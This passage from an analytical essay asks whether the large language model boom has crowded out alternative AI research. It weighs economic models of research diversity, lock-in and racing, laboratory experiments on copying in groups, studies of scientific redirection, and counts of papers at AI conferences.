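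A boom also brings in more people who might overtake an invention, so v probably rises. That weakens this result's apparent support for the claim that the boom has helped everyone.

| Chance of being overtaken (v) | Researcher's share for the dormant technology | Planner's share | Growth needed to match the planner's original amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | none |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 12.9% | 3.4 times |
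| 0.75 | 1.2% | 14.2% | 12 times |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 15.0% | 66 times |
| 1 | 0% | 15.5% | no growth is enough |

If a boom pushed v from 0.5 to 0.9, total effort would have to grow 17-fold to keep effort on the dormant technology constant. A planner would still devote about 15% of the larger total to that technology, so growth alone would never raise its share to the level the planner would choose.

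It's not obvious what value of v applies to research on other routes to AGI. Most newcomers work on LLMs, so they can't easily overtake an invention in program synthesis. If v rose only for LLM work, researchers would spend slightly more time on alternatives, because improvements to LLMs would go out of date faster.

Acemoglu's model also fits AI badly in one respect. In the model, a change in consumers' tastes or a rise in the oil price causes the takeover, so p stays the same however little research anyone does. A rival to LLMs would presumably take over only by becoming good enough, which depends on research. Neglecting the rival would then lower p, and a low p would make the neglect look sensible.

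In a fuller version of the model, with many products and continuous time, Acemoglu finds an equilibrium in which nobody works on dormant technologies. If dormant technologies take over from active ones often enough, the economy grows more slowly than it could. He warns against applying this result directly to history, because even a list of cases where more variety would have led to better outcomes wouldn't prove that variety was the better choice beforehand.

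### Researchers who want something else

Acemoglu discusses a partial remedy, a mixed population of researchers. Some may be better suited to the dormant technology, enjoy working on it more, or think it will take over sooner. The two-period example shows why the remedy is only partial. A researcher who puts p at 0.9 instead of 0.5 spends 15.5% of the time on the dormant technology. Even one who is certain that it will take over spends only 20%, because the active technology sells in the meantime. More than three quarters of researchers would have to put p at 0.9 to raise the average to the planner's 12.9%.

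Researchers who don't care about revenue make much more difference. If everyone else still devotes 3.8% of their research to the dormant technology, only about 9% of researchers need to work on it full-time to raise the average to 12.9%. So a modest number of academics who ignore revenue could matter more than a general shift of opinion. Measuring how much AI researchers' beliefs actually differ would require surveys.

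### Too many competitors, or too few colleagues

The economist Samuel Kortum published a reply alongside Acemoglu's paper. Kortum (2012), in *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, built a simpler model in which the alternative technology is easier to improve, because it has more untapped opportunities. Revenue-seeking researchers split themselves between the two technologies, and the share working on the alternative is

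share = [(e − 1)s − r] ÷ (e × a)

where e is how many times easier the alternative is to improve, s is the yearly rate at which it takes over, r is the interest rate, and a is the pace of innovation if everyone worked on the current technology. Suppose that the alternative is twice as easy to improve, s is 10%, r is 5% and a is 1. Then 2.5% of researchers work on the alternative. Kortum's planner would put all of them on it, so as to be ready when it takes over. The planner in this model therefore wants less diversity than the market provides, the reverse of Acemoglu's result, although both models imply that the market neglects the alternative.

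Kortum doesn't discuss growth in the number of researchers, but the formula implies that it wouldn't change how many people work on the alternative. If the field grows fivefold, a rises from 1 to 5 and the share working on the alternative falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. That is 25 people in a field of 1,000 and still 25 in a field of 5,000, so all the newcomers work on the current technology. This happens because an invention for the alternative is worth making only if it's likely to survive until the takeover, which depends on how many rivals are working on the alternative, not on how many are working on something else.

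Kortum doubted that this kind of competition holds back much real research. He suspected that researchers on a neglected technology are more likely to attract others than to scare them off, because they learn from one another and invent things the others need. Good electric cars, for example, needed good batteries, which needed a large group of talented people working on them. On that view the obstacle is "not too much competition but lack of a critical mass". Kortum admitted that this was speculative and that nobody had put it into a model. Kitcher had found a similar trap among prize-seeking scientists, but in his account the few researchers in a small group didn't make its work more attractive by teaching one another.

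The disagreement matters for AI because a start-up working on world models would benefit from having few rivals if Acemoglu is right about competition, but from having more if Kortum's suspicion is right.

### Crowding into the most rewarding problems

Inventors may crowd into the same areas even if they capture the full value of what they invent, as Hopenhayn and Squintani showed in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021). Like Kitcher's prize-seekers, an inventor who joins a popular problem ignores how this reduces the chances of reward for the researchers already there.

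Hopenhayn and Squintani add the passage of time. In their example, two researchers have two periods to work on two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. In each period, a researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working together have a 1/2 chance. In the second period, both work on the most valuable problem left. The expected total value is 2.50 if both start on the more valuable problem and 2.55 if they start on different problems. But if one researcher starts on the more valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from starting on the lesser one, so both start on the more valuable problem even though the expected total is lower.

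The planner can spread researchers across problems because a valuable problem left unsolved this year keeps its value and can be solved next year. A competitor has no reason to wait, since a rival may solve it first. In a larger version of the model, researchers must also pay to move to a new problem when a rival solves theirs, and crowding forces more of them to move each time.

The loss in the small example is about 2%, but it can be much larger in the version with moving costs. For that version, Hopenhayn and Squintani used an earlier estimate of how widely patents vary in value and found that the market achieved only 28% of the best possible result. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends heavily on a few inventions being worth far more than the rest.

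Hopenhayn and Squintani's main assumption is that the number of researchers is fixed, so everyone who enters a popular area is unavailable to the others. They point out that if the supply of researchers at a given cost were unlimited, people entering one area would have no effect on the others, but they expect their results to hold for cases in between. AI is surely such a case, because the number of experienced AI researchers was limited in 2023, but universities can train more, and physicists and programmers can retrain.

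The model also concerns separate inventions, each with its own value, rather than different methods of reaching the same one. It therefore applies more directly to the choice between building a better chatbot and building a robot's world model than to the choice between two routes to AGI. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidising the less rewarding areas. Prizes could help if they went to neglected areas, but some prizes and academic career incentives may make things worse by drawing researchers to the same few high-profile breakthroughs.

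Over the very long run, inventors have spread out. *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space* compares the claims in more than 11 million US patents from 1836 to 2023 and finds that inventions have become less similar. Patent interferences, which occur when people independently invent the same thing at about the same time, became 98% rarer. This evidence covers the whole economy over nearly two centuries, so it can't rule out inventors crowding together within one field for a decade. Different ways of representing the same patent text on a computer can also produce opposite results.

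### Racing towards quick results

Firms can also choose badly between hard and easy projects. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) argue that firms race to discover easy inventions that are less valuable, and take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the value. Ordinary patents and prizes may not fix this, because they reward a discovery regardless of what people could have discovered instead. According to the version of the abstract in Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may even leave society worse off than no policy.

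The model's main assumptions, as Hopenhayn and Squintani describe them, are that researchers can switch projects at no cost and that rivals in a race don't duplicate each other's efforts. Under these assumptions, it is best to put everyone on the most valuable project, finish it, and move on to the next. The model therefore can't support the criticism that AI needs more variety, only the complaint that firms have picked the wrong project.

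Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) connect the race to booms in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*. In their example, firms in a pandemic can work on a vaccine worth 10 or an easier drug worth 6. Once either exists, the other is worth half as much. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total value of 13 (10 + 3), and inventing the drug first gives 11 (6 + 5).

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm working alone would need four years on average to invent the vaccine and two to invent the drug, and that firms discount the future at 5% a year. If there are two firms, neither gains by leaving the vaccine for the drug, but if there are three, each would gain slightly by switching, even though the vaccine is still the better first project for society. A firm with many rivals is unlikely to win the race for the second invention, so it cares more about winning something now.

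When a field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter, and each is more tempted to choose quick projects. Total research can therefore rise while firms neglect hard, valuable projects. Bryan and colleagues estimated this effect from drug companies' choices in the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Under the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% remained when they assumed that firms captured the full social value of their inventions, so racing between firms accounted for the smaller part. The rest arose because vaccine makers can't charge for much of the good their vaccines do.

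Firms in this model race for the quick project only if it offers the higher expected payoff per year of work. In AI, the quick project would be the next version of an LLM, which takes months and sells immediately, and the slow one would be another route to AGI, which might take many years. A laboratory might still choose the slow project, however many rivals it has, if it thinks that AGI would be worth trillions and that another route has a real chance of reaching it. A laboratory that stays with LLMs may believe that they are also the fastest route to AGI.

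### Lock-in and the hardware lottery

In the models so far, people would switch to another technology as soon as it offered them more. Lock-in makes switching harder. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

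Suppose that people get 2 points from choosing the technology they prefer, and 0.1 points for each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Then someone who prefers A will still choose B once B is more than 20 adopters ahead. People arrive in random order, so the lead wanders back and forth until one technology gets more than 20 ahead, and from then on everybody chooses it. Chance among the early adopters therefore decides which technology wins, and the winner may be the one that would have been worse if both had received the same support.

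The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that the evidence for a better layout was weak. If there was no better layout, QWERTY shows only that a standard can last, which is less worrying than a standard lasting when a better one exists.

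The software and benchmarks that LLM researchers share make lock-in plausible. But adopters in Arthur's model choose a technology based on what it offers at the time. Investors can fund an approach at a loss for years in the hope of a large profit later, which makes lock-in easier to escape if they believe strongly enough in an alternative.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its competitors. Graphics chips, which multiply large tables of numbers quickly, helped revive neural networks. Ideas that need other kinds of calculation look slow and expensive on these chips, so researchers may drop them before anyone finds out how good they could have been. Designing a chip for such an idea would take years and tens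 of millions of dollars, which few people will spend on something unproven.

The hardware lottery affects some alternatives to LLMs more than others. A JEPA world model is a neural network, so it runs well on the chips that firms bought to train LLMs. Spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons signal in timed pulses, run poorly on those chips. Searching through many short programs may also be a poor fit, except where a neural network guides the search. If the hardware lottery explains much of LLMs' dominance, it should have held back the approaches that differ most from LLMs the most.

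*Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes* models a cycle in which setbacks at the technological frontier push firms into niches, and growing competition in the niches pushes them back to the frontier. The cycle can stop if results at the frontier are too disappointing. The model is therefore less reassuring than the argument that laboratories will turn to other ideas if LLMs stall.

### When a dominant technology helps its rivals

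Donald (2025) argues in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation* that economists have exaggerated lock-in. Many models assume that a new technology starts from scratch, but its inventors can often borrow from the old one. Tesla's engineers, for example, built the company's first prototype by removing the engine from a petrol car and filling the space with batteries. The less advanced technology has more to borrow, so it can catch up.

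In Donald's model, the number of scientists on a technology depends on subsidies, on how productive research on it is, and on the size of its market. A large market favours the leader, and spillovers favour the laggard. With two technologies, lock-in occurs when

total spillovers < η(1 − α)(σ − 1)

The total is the sum of how strongly progress in each technology raises the productivity of research on the other. On the right, σ measures how readily buyers swap one product for the other, η measures how much research output grows as more scientists join, and α is the share of production that depends on inputs such as fuel. If σ is 3, η is 0.5 and α is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.8. To avoid lock-in, a 10% advance in either technology would have to make research on the other about 4% more productive.

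Donald used citations between US patents to estimate the spillovers between clean and dirty technologies, and found them strong enough to prevent lock-in in both transport and electricity generation. Without these spillovers, the model showed dirty technologies becoming more entrenched during the 2010s, the opposite of what happened. Learning by doing, which people often credit for cheap solar panels, made lock-in worse in the model because producers get the most practice with the technology that already sells the most.

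Even when an economy escapes lock-in, the transition can be slow. In the model, with a carbon price of $51 and a subsidy equivalent to a 30% tax credit, the transition to clean technology took 83 years to get halfway in transport and 97 in electricity. These times are so long partly because technologies in the model improve by only about 2% a year. By Donald's formula, faster progress shortens the transition roughly in proportion, so these times shouldn't be applied to AI.

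Donald also assumes a fixed number of scientists, so spillovers can change how they divide but can't add any. Letting the number grow, which Donald doesn't do, gives a condition for when the dominance of LLMs would increase work on the alternatives. With subsidies unchanged, the amount of work on an alternative is multiplied by

growth in LLM effort × (relative productivity × relative reward)^(1/(1 − η))

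Each term compares a ratio under the LLM boom with what it would have been without the boom. For relative productivity, it is the ratio of research productivity on the alternative to that on LLMs. For relative reward, it is the ratio of what success on each would earn. Dominance raises effort on the alternative if the result is above 1 and crowds it out if below 1.

Suppose that η is 0.5 and the boom has multiplied LLM effort by ten. If the alternative's relative reward has halved and its relative productivity hasn't changed, work on it is 2.5 times what it would have been without the boom. If the relative reward has fallen to a quarter, work on it is more than a third lower than it would have been. But if spillovers from LLMs have also doubled its relative productivity, work on it is again 2.5 times what it would have been.

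The growth term is probably much smaller for talent than for money. Spillovers are easy to overcount, because a spillover raises an alternative's relative productivity only if it helps the alternative more than it helps LLMs. An LLM that lets everyone write code twice as fast gives researchers no new reason to leave LLM research, though it does help those already working on alternatives get more done. If LLM companies bid up the price of chips, an alternative that needs many chips but has little revenue may lose part of that benefit. Spending data are needed to measure how large these effects have been in AI.

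## Experiments on groups and natural experiments in science

The models described so far depend on how readily people copy success and how easily they change direction. Researchers have studied both behaviors, in laboratory groups and among working scientists. None of these studies involves rival routes to AGI, so their results apply to AI only if AI research resembles the settings studied. But the studies can show cause and effect, which a count of AI papers can't.

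### Copying in the laboratory

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and showed them the scores of their neighbours in a network. Members of a group tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was equally good. So people can herd without pressure from investors or fashionable employers. The herding did no harm here because the neglected answer was no better.

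Mason and Watts (2012) tested a harder problem in 256 web experiments. Groups of 16 people searched a map for the most rewarding position and shared what they found through different networks, some of which spread news faster than others. On average, these groups did better than people who searched alone. Fast networks also did better than slow ones, although the map had features that earlier theorists expected to favour slow networks. On this evidence, spreading news of the latest success quickly is unlikely to do a field much harm.

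Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, got the opposite result. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier, put them in groups of six, and asked each student to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. The students started with six ingredients and could combine any three, which allowed 56 remedies. Each had 72 attempts, saw a score after every one, and earned more money for a higher total.

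Two of the 56 remedies each unlocked a new ingredient, one leading to path A and the other to path B. Players who continued along either path found better and better ingredients, but after the third new ingredient, they could get further only by combining it with the third ingredient from the other path.

In 12 of the groups, after each attempt, every player saw what the other five had made. In the other 12, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's remedies for the first 36 attempts. After that, they occasionally visited another pair for three attempts and then went back.

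The fully connected groups scored higher at first. Six of the 12 found the third ingredient on path A and four found the one on path B, but none found both. Of the 12 groups divided into pairs, seven found both, and all seven then combined them. Chance would produce a gap that wide about once in 200 tries.

Copying explains the difference. In almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so in a fully connected group, one lucky find led everyone down the same path. The first steps on the other path then gave worse results than what they already had, so nobody took them.

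According to Derex and Boyd, Mason and Watts got a different answer because players on their map could move from any position to any other. A group stuck in a mediocre position could escape with one bold guess. In the remedy game, one guess was not enough because a player first had to work through the poorer steps of the second path.

Derex and Boyd designed their game so that players needed both paths. The experiment shows how copying can hurt a group when the best solution combines ideas that people developed separately, but it doesn't show how often real problems are like that. Isolation didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five divided groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, the pairs chose different paths but converged on one after visiting each other. *Divide and conquer*, a follow-up by Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), found that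 intermediate levels of separation work best.

Which experiment is the better guide to AI depends partly on whether AGI will combine LLMs with something else. Chollet is betting that it will, since he plans to have neural networks guide a search through programs. If he is right, somebody has to develop program search while most of the field works on neural networks. In the remedy game, one pair out of three was enough to keep a second path open, which suggests that a minority of AI researchers could do the same if it were large enough to make progress.

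It also depends on whether researchers can jump straight to a good version of another approach. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data-science competition whose designers assumed that people can't. Participants could improve their own solutions only in small steps, but they could copy somebody else's solution however different it was from their own. The designers argued that people explore in small steps when exploration requires a substantial investment. Training a large AI system from scratch surely requires one, so AI is probably more like the remedy game than the map in this respect.

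A group's performance also depends on how its members copy each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reports simulations in which well-connected groups outperformed poorly connected ones when members copied the most common solution they saw, but did worse when members copied the best one. AI researchers copy in both ways, following the leader on a benchmark and using whatever design most of their colleagues use.

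*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which people can either copy each other or work together on solutions that neither would have found alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than individuals working independently. But if members collaborated for at least one round before they started copying, the fully connected group did better than a group arranged in a line. Connection was harmful mainly when it led people to copy too early.

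In *Facts and Figuring* (2014), an experiment based on a detective game, tightly clustered groups solved the most problems and covered more new information with each search, but they proposed fewer distinct theories than groups whose contacts were more spread out. A research field could likewise gather evidence efficiently while considering only a few explanations of it. If so, a large number of benchmark results on LLMs would be little evidence of how widely AI researchers are searching for other designs.

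### When an eminent scientist dies

A student in a laboratory game loses at most a few euros by trying another approach, whereas a scientist may lose years of expertise and a reputation. To find out what happens in real research, economists look for events that change a field for reasons unrelated to the state of its ideas.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used the text and keywords of each scientist's recent papers to map 3,076 small subfields. They then compared the change in each subfield after the death with the change over the same years in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

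The dead scientist's coauthors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everybody else published 8.6% more. Coauthors accounted for only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by an estimated 5.2%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The gap between the two groups widened over time, and it took about five years for the new work to fully offset the coauthors' decline.

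These changes are small in absolute terms. Non-collaborators published on average about 3.3 papers a year in each subfield, so an 8.6% increase is about one extra paper every three or four years. Each scientist had about seven subfields, so a death led to roughly two extra papers a year in total.

The newcomers' papers were unusually good, if citations are a fair guide:

| Citation rank among all papers published that year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
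|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the new authors were established scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions with ideas from elsewhere but rarely overturned what the dead scientist had believed. The growth came from papers that cited no earlier work in the subfield.

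The eminent scientists had little direct power to block rivals. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders didn't want to challenge a famous figure. Entry rose by about 13% after the death of a scientist with above-median citations, and by about 4%, which could be chance, after the death of one with fewer. Entry was also weaker where the dead scientist's collaborators held influential positions, but these comparisons are correlations, and several of the differences could be chance.

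The outsiders who entered these subfields didn't publish more in total, so their new papers replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. If AI researchers are similar, somebody who moved from program synthesis to LLMs in 2023 probably cut their program synthesis work by about as much as they added in LLM work. LLMs would then have crowded out other research in that person's time. This result doesn't apply to students and physicists who came into AI because of LLMs, since they had no earlier AI research to give up.

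The rest of the study applies to AI only if the prominence of LLMs deters people the way a famous scientist does. That is plausible for a doctoral student who worries about what reviewers and employers want, but less so for a company that stays with LLMs because they sell. A scientist's death also leaves the subfield's methods intact, whereas a stall in LLM progress would cast doubt on the methods themselves. However, outsiders entered most where the scientist's research programme had already been losing momentum, so a stall might attract more of them than the average figures suggest.

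Computing power is a further difficulty. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, because insiders are likely to control access to it. They found effects of similar size in subfields that rely on clinical trials, the closest thing to big science in their data, but the sample was too small to conclude much from. They also leave open whether any of this holds in industry. If it doesn't, the next approach after a stall would probably come from people already inside the companies that own the chips.

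### The price of changing direction

A funder can also pay researchers to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money this takes. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any project, but it also issues calls for research on particular topics, with money set aside for each. Myers compared the topics of these calls with the past work of the scientists who could have applied.

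Scientists mostly applied for funding when the call was close to their existing work. Money also mattered, but much less. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

A larger pool of funding also attracts more competitors, which makes applying less worthwhile. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, explains that an analyst who ignores this will underestimate how much scientists care about money. Myers therefore first estimated how many rivals each scientist would expect, and then how the scientist would respond to the money given that number. Even with this correction, a 10% increase in expected funding led to only about a 1% change in how similar a scientist's work was to the topic.

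An earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the cost in dollars. Shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, took a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. At that rate, shifting 1,000 scientists would cost about $1 billion a year.

That is a lot of money for a university or a charity, but not for investors who are committing trillions of dollars to AI, even if AI researchers cost more to move. If a researcher's pay and computing power cost $2 million a year and the four-fold figure also applies to AI, moving 1,000 researchers would take another $6 billion a year. Deciding where to move them would be a bigger obstacle for investors.

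It is hard to judge whether the four-fold figure applies to AI. Shared tools should make it easier to change topics in AI than in biomedicine, but AI researchers may have to give up a large salary to leave LLM work. Myers also measured people's choices while they could still seek funding for their existing topics. If progress on LLMs stalled, researchers would have less to lose by leaving.

Myers found that winning a targeted grant had a lasting effect on the direction of a scientist's work, and that these grants led to at least as many papers as ordinary ones. So paying scientists to spread out across topics needn't reduce their output. But Myers thought that changing a whole area over the long run would probably require "much larger, sustained levels of investments" (quoted in Dinerstein, *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*).

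### If language models stalled

The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that laboratories will try other proposals if scaling stops working. Among these studies, the remedy game comes closest to testing this, and the result is discouraging. Fully connected groups produced their best remedy after 35 attempts on average, and they didn't develop the other path in the roughly 35 attempts they had left. Lack of progress wasn't enough to make them go back, because the early steps of the other path were still worth less than the remedy they had.

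AI companies have two advantages over those players. They know that other approaches exist, whereas the players did not know that a second path would help. They can also afford to lose money for years, while a player had only 72 attempts and was paid according to total score. A company that kept selling its existing LLMs might still behave like the players, especially if its investors wanted profits soon.

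If researchers started to leave LLM research, Myers's results suggest that most would first move to similar work. Someone who trains LLMs by reinforcement learning could switch to training agents inside a world model and keep most of their expertise. Switching to brain-inspired chips or logic engines would mean giving up much more of it. The approaches most like LLMs could therefore gain researchers quickly, while the least similar ones could take years to attract them unless funders paid a lot to move people there.

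In the life sciences, newcomers arrived gradually over at least five years, mainly from other subfields, and brought ideas already developed there. Money could speed this up in AI, but it would be harder to speed up the early work that makes another approach advanced enough for newcomers to build on. If the LLM boom has reduced that early work, the field would recover from a stall more slowly, however many researchers were willing to switch.

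## What publication records show about AI research

Papers are the best public record of what AI researchers work on. Comparing those from before and after ChatGPT can show whether work outside LLMs has shrunk as a share of the field, in absolute terms, or not at all. Some analysts measure how varied the papers' topics are, and others count the papers on each approach.

### How to measure diversity

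*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) distinguishes variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly papers are spread over them) and disparity (how different the topics are), and uses three measures that combine them in different ways.

Balance depends only on each topic's share of the papers. A common version is

balance = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of topic i. This is the chance that two papers picked at random are about different topics. Rao-Stirling diversity adds the distance between those topics:

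Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, and the sum runs over every pair of topics, counted in both orders. Klinger and colleagues treated two topics as close if they often occurred in the same papers. Weitzman's measure leaves out the shares. It arranges the topics in a family tree, joining the closest ones first, and adds up the distances at which the branches join.

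Suppose a field has three topics: training LLMs, testing LLMs and program synthesis. The two LLM topics are 0.2 apart, and program synthesis is 0.8 from each.

| Measure | One third of papers on each topic | 49% training, 49% testing, 2% program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Rao-Stirling | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Weitzman | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Rao-Stirling diversity falls by two thirds, which fits the complaint that everyone is doing the same thing. The reply that somebody is still working on program synthesis fits Weitzman's measure, which doesn't change. Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity depend on shares rather than absolute numbers, so whether the 2% is two people or two thousand doesn't affect either measure, and neither would change if the field grew tenfold with the same shares.

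Jensen-Shannon distance compares papers directly, without sorting them into topics. It treats each paper as a list of terms with their frequencies, P for one paper and Q for the other. If M is the average of P and Q, then

distance = √[½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)]

The distance between two papers is 0 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. For example, if one paper's terms are half "transformer" and half "benchmark", and another's are half "transformer" and half "robot", the distance between them is 0.71. The average distance over many random pairs of papers measures the diversity of a whole field.

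### Diversity before ChatGPT

Klinger and colleagues applied their measures to AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. They started with 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI. Software then grouped words that tended to appear in the same abstracts into more than 550 usable topics.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning took off, and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. Because 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018, recent fashions might have distorted the topics. Klinger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 1,000 papers from each year and got broadly the same result, though some versions showed a decline at the end.

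Topic diversity rose during the first years of the deep learning boom, as researchers applied the method to images, language, security and health, and each application brought new topics. Meanwhile, topics associated with symbolic methods lost share. By these measures, a paper that applies a standard neural network to a pandemic can add as much diversity as a paper on a new route to AGI. Chollet's claim that people used to explore more directions was about methods, so these results can't confirm or refute it.

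Papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure than papers without one when Klinger and colleagues repeatedly compared samples of 1,000 from each group. They also compared 188 organisations over 2018–2020, adjusting for how much each published. In 15 of the 18 estimates, company research was narrower, but only five were statistically significant. Research at some leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford, seemed about as narrow as research at Google and Microsoft.

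Companies took part in fewer than a fifth of the papers, so the narrowness of their own research can't have affected the average much. They might have influenced other researchers, since their papers received about twice as many citations as other papers and 60% had a university co-author. Klinger and colleagues suspected this but couldn't test it.

They also admitted that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay about their findings, adds that concentration might make research more efficient by steering people away from dead ends. Both points are fair. The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT. At that time the dominant approach was deep learning in general, so LeCun's world models would have counted as mainstream.

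### Computer science since 2015

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, about 440,000 of them in computer science. They studied whether scientists' use of LLMs had changed how science is done and written up, not whether LLM research was displacing other research. But they also measured how much papers in each year differed from one another, using the average Jensen-Shannon distance between them.

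The average distance between papers hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost in a straight line over the decade, by 0.016 from about 0.98. Most pairs of papers share very little, so the average starts close to its maximum. If two papers use their shared terms equally often, those terms make up about 4% of each paper at a distance of 0.98 and about 7% at 0.964. The overlap between two random papers may therefore have nearly doubled.

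The decline began long before ChatGPT and, if anything, slowed afterwards, from about 0.0019 a year through 2022 to 0.0011 a year since. The slowdown narrowly passes the main statistical test but fails others, and the data cover only three years after 2022. Still, if LLMs had suddenly narrowed the field, the decline should have sped up, and it didn't. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to computer scientists converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

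Two other things could have produced much of the decline. The first is that AI may have come to make up a larger share of computer science. Bekkerman and colleagues measured the whole discipline, so this shift would lower the average distance between papers even if AI itself stayed as varied as before. Suppose that two AI papers are typically 0.95 apart and any other two papers 0.99. If AI grew from a fifth of computer science to two thirds, the average would fall by 0.016, which is the whole observed decline. This would also explain how diversity could rise within AI until 2017, as Klinger and colleagues found, while already falling across computer science.

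Alternatively, papers may have come to look more alike for reasons unrelated to their subject. In the life and health sciences, Bekkerman and colleagues found an apparent loss of diversity that mostly disappeared when they removed standard phrases about licences, funding and ethics. They didn't do the same for computer science, but the full name of the NeurIPS conference rose from the 107th most common term in computer science papers to the 15th, and the average list of references grew from 682 words to 1,261. Some of the new similarity probably comes from papers citing the same few conferences.

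### Counting papers

Diversity measures can't show whether the amount of work outside LLMs has fallen. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers accepted at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. The conferences are ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Software extracted keywords from each paper.

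| Year | All papers | With a language-model keyword | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 (under 4%) | about 8,400 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 (8%) | about 11,200 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 (19%) | about 16,100 |

At the leading AI conferences, the number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled in three years, although their share fell from at least 96% to 81%. These papers account for about 70% of the growth since 2022. By these figures, the LLM boom didn't shrink the rest of AI research at those conferences.

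Whether it slowed the growth of that research depends on what would have happened otherwise. The conferences as a whole grew by 29% a year between 2017 and 2022. If other papers had kept up that pace, there would have been about 18,000 of them in 2025, or 2,000 more than there were. But growth had already slowed to 17% a year between 2019 and 2022. At that rate there would have been about 13,500, or 2,600 fewer than there were. The same data therefore suggest crowding out if the trend starts in 2017 and the opposite if it starts in 2019. Khanbayov and Kurban decline to say what caused the growth.

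The keyword counts also miss many LLM papers. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to read the titles and abstracts of papers from 77 computer science conferences, and found 2,027 LLM papers in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. By 2024, LLM papers made up more than 60% of papers at language conferences, around 20% at machine-learning conferences and roughly 10% at computer-vision conferences. Applying those percentages to the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied gives a share of about 26% in 2024, well above the 19% from the keyword count for 2025.

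Only a very large undercount would reverse the main result. Other work would have fallen below its 2022 level of 8,400 papers only if LLM papers made up more than 58% of the 2025 total. The keywords surely missed some LLM papers in 2022 too, which raises that threshold further.

A fall in the number of non-LLM papers is more plausible in language research alone. ACL accepted 1,651 papers in 2022 and 2,755 in 2024. If 60% of the 2024 papers were about LLMs, about 1,100 were not. That would be a drop from 2022 unless at least a third of that year's papers were about LLMs. This is possible because Xia and colleagues count earlier systems, such as Google's 2018 BERT, as LLMs.

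### Topics that shrank

Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of ACL papers on several older language tasks, including grammar correction and working out which noun a pronoun refers to, had stalled or declined. Papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been flat since 2022.

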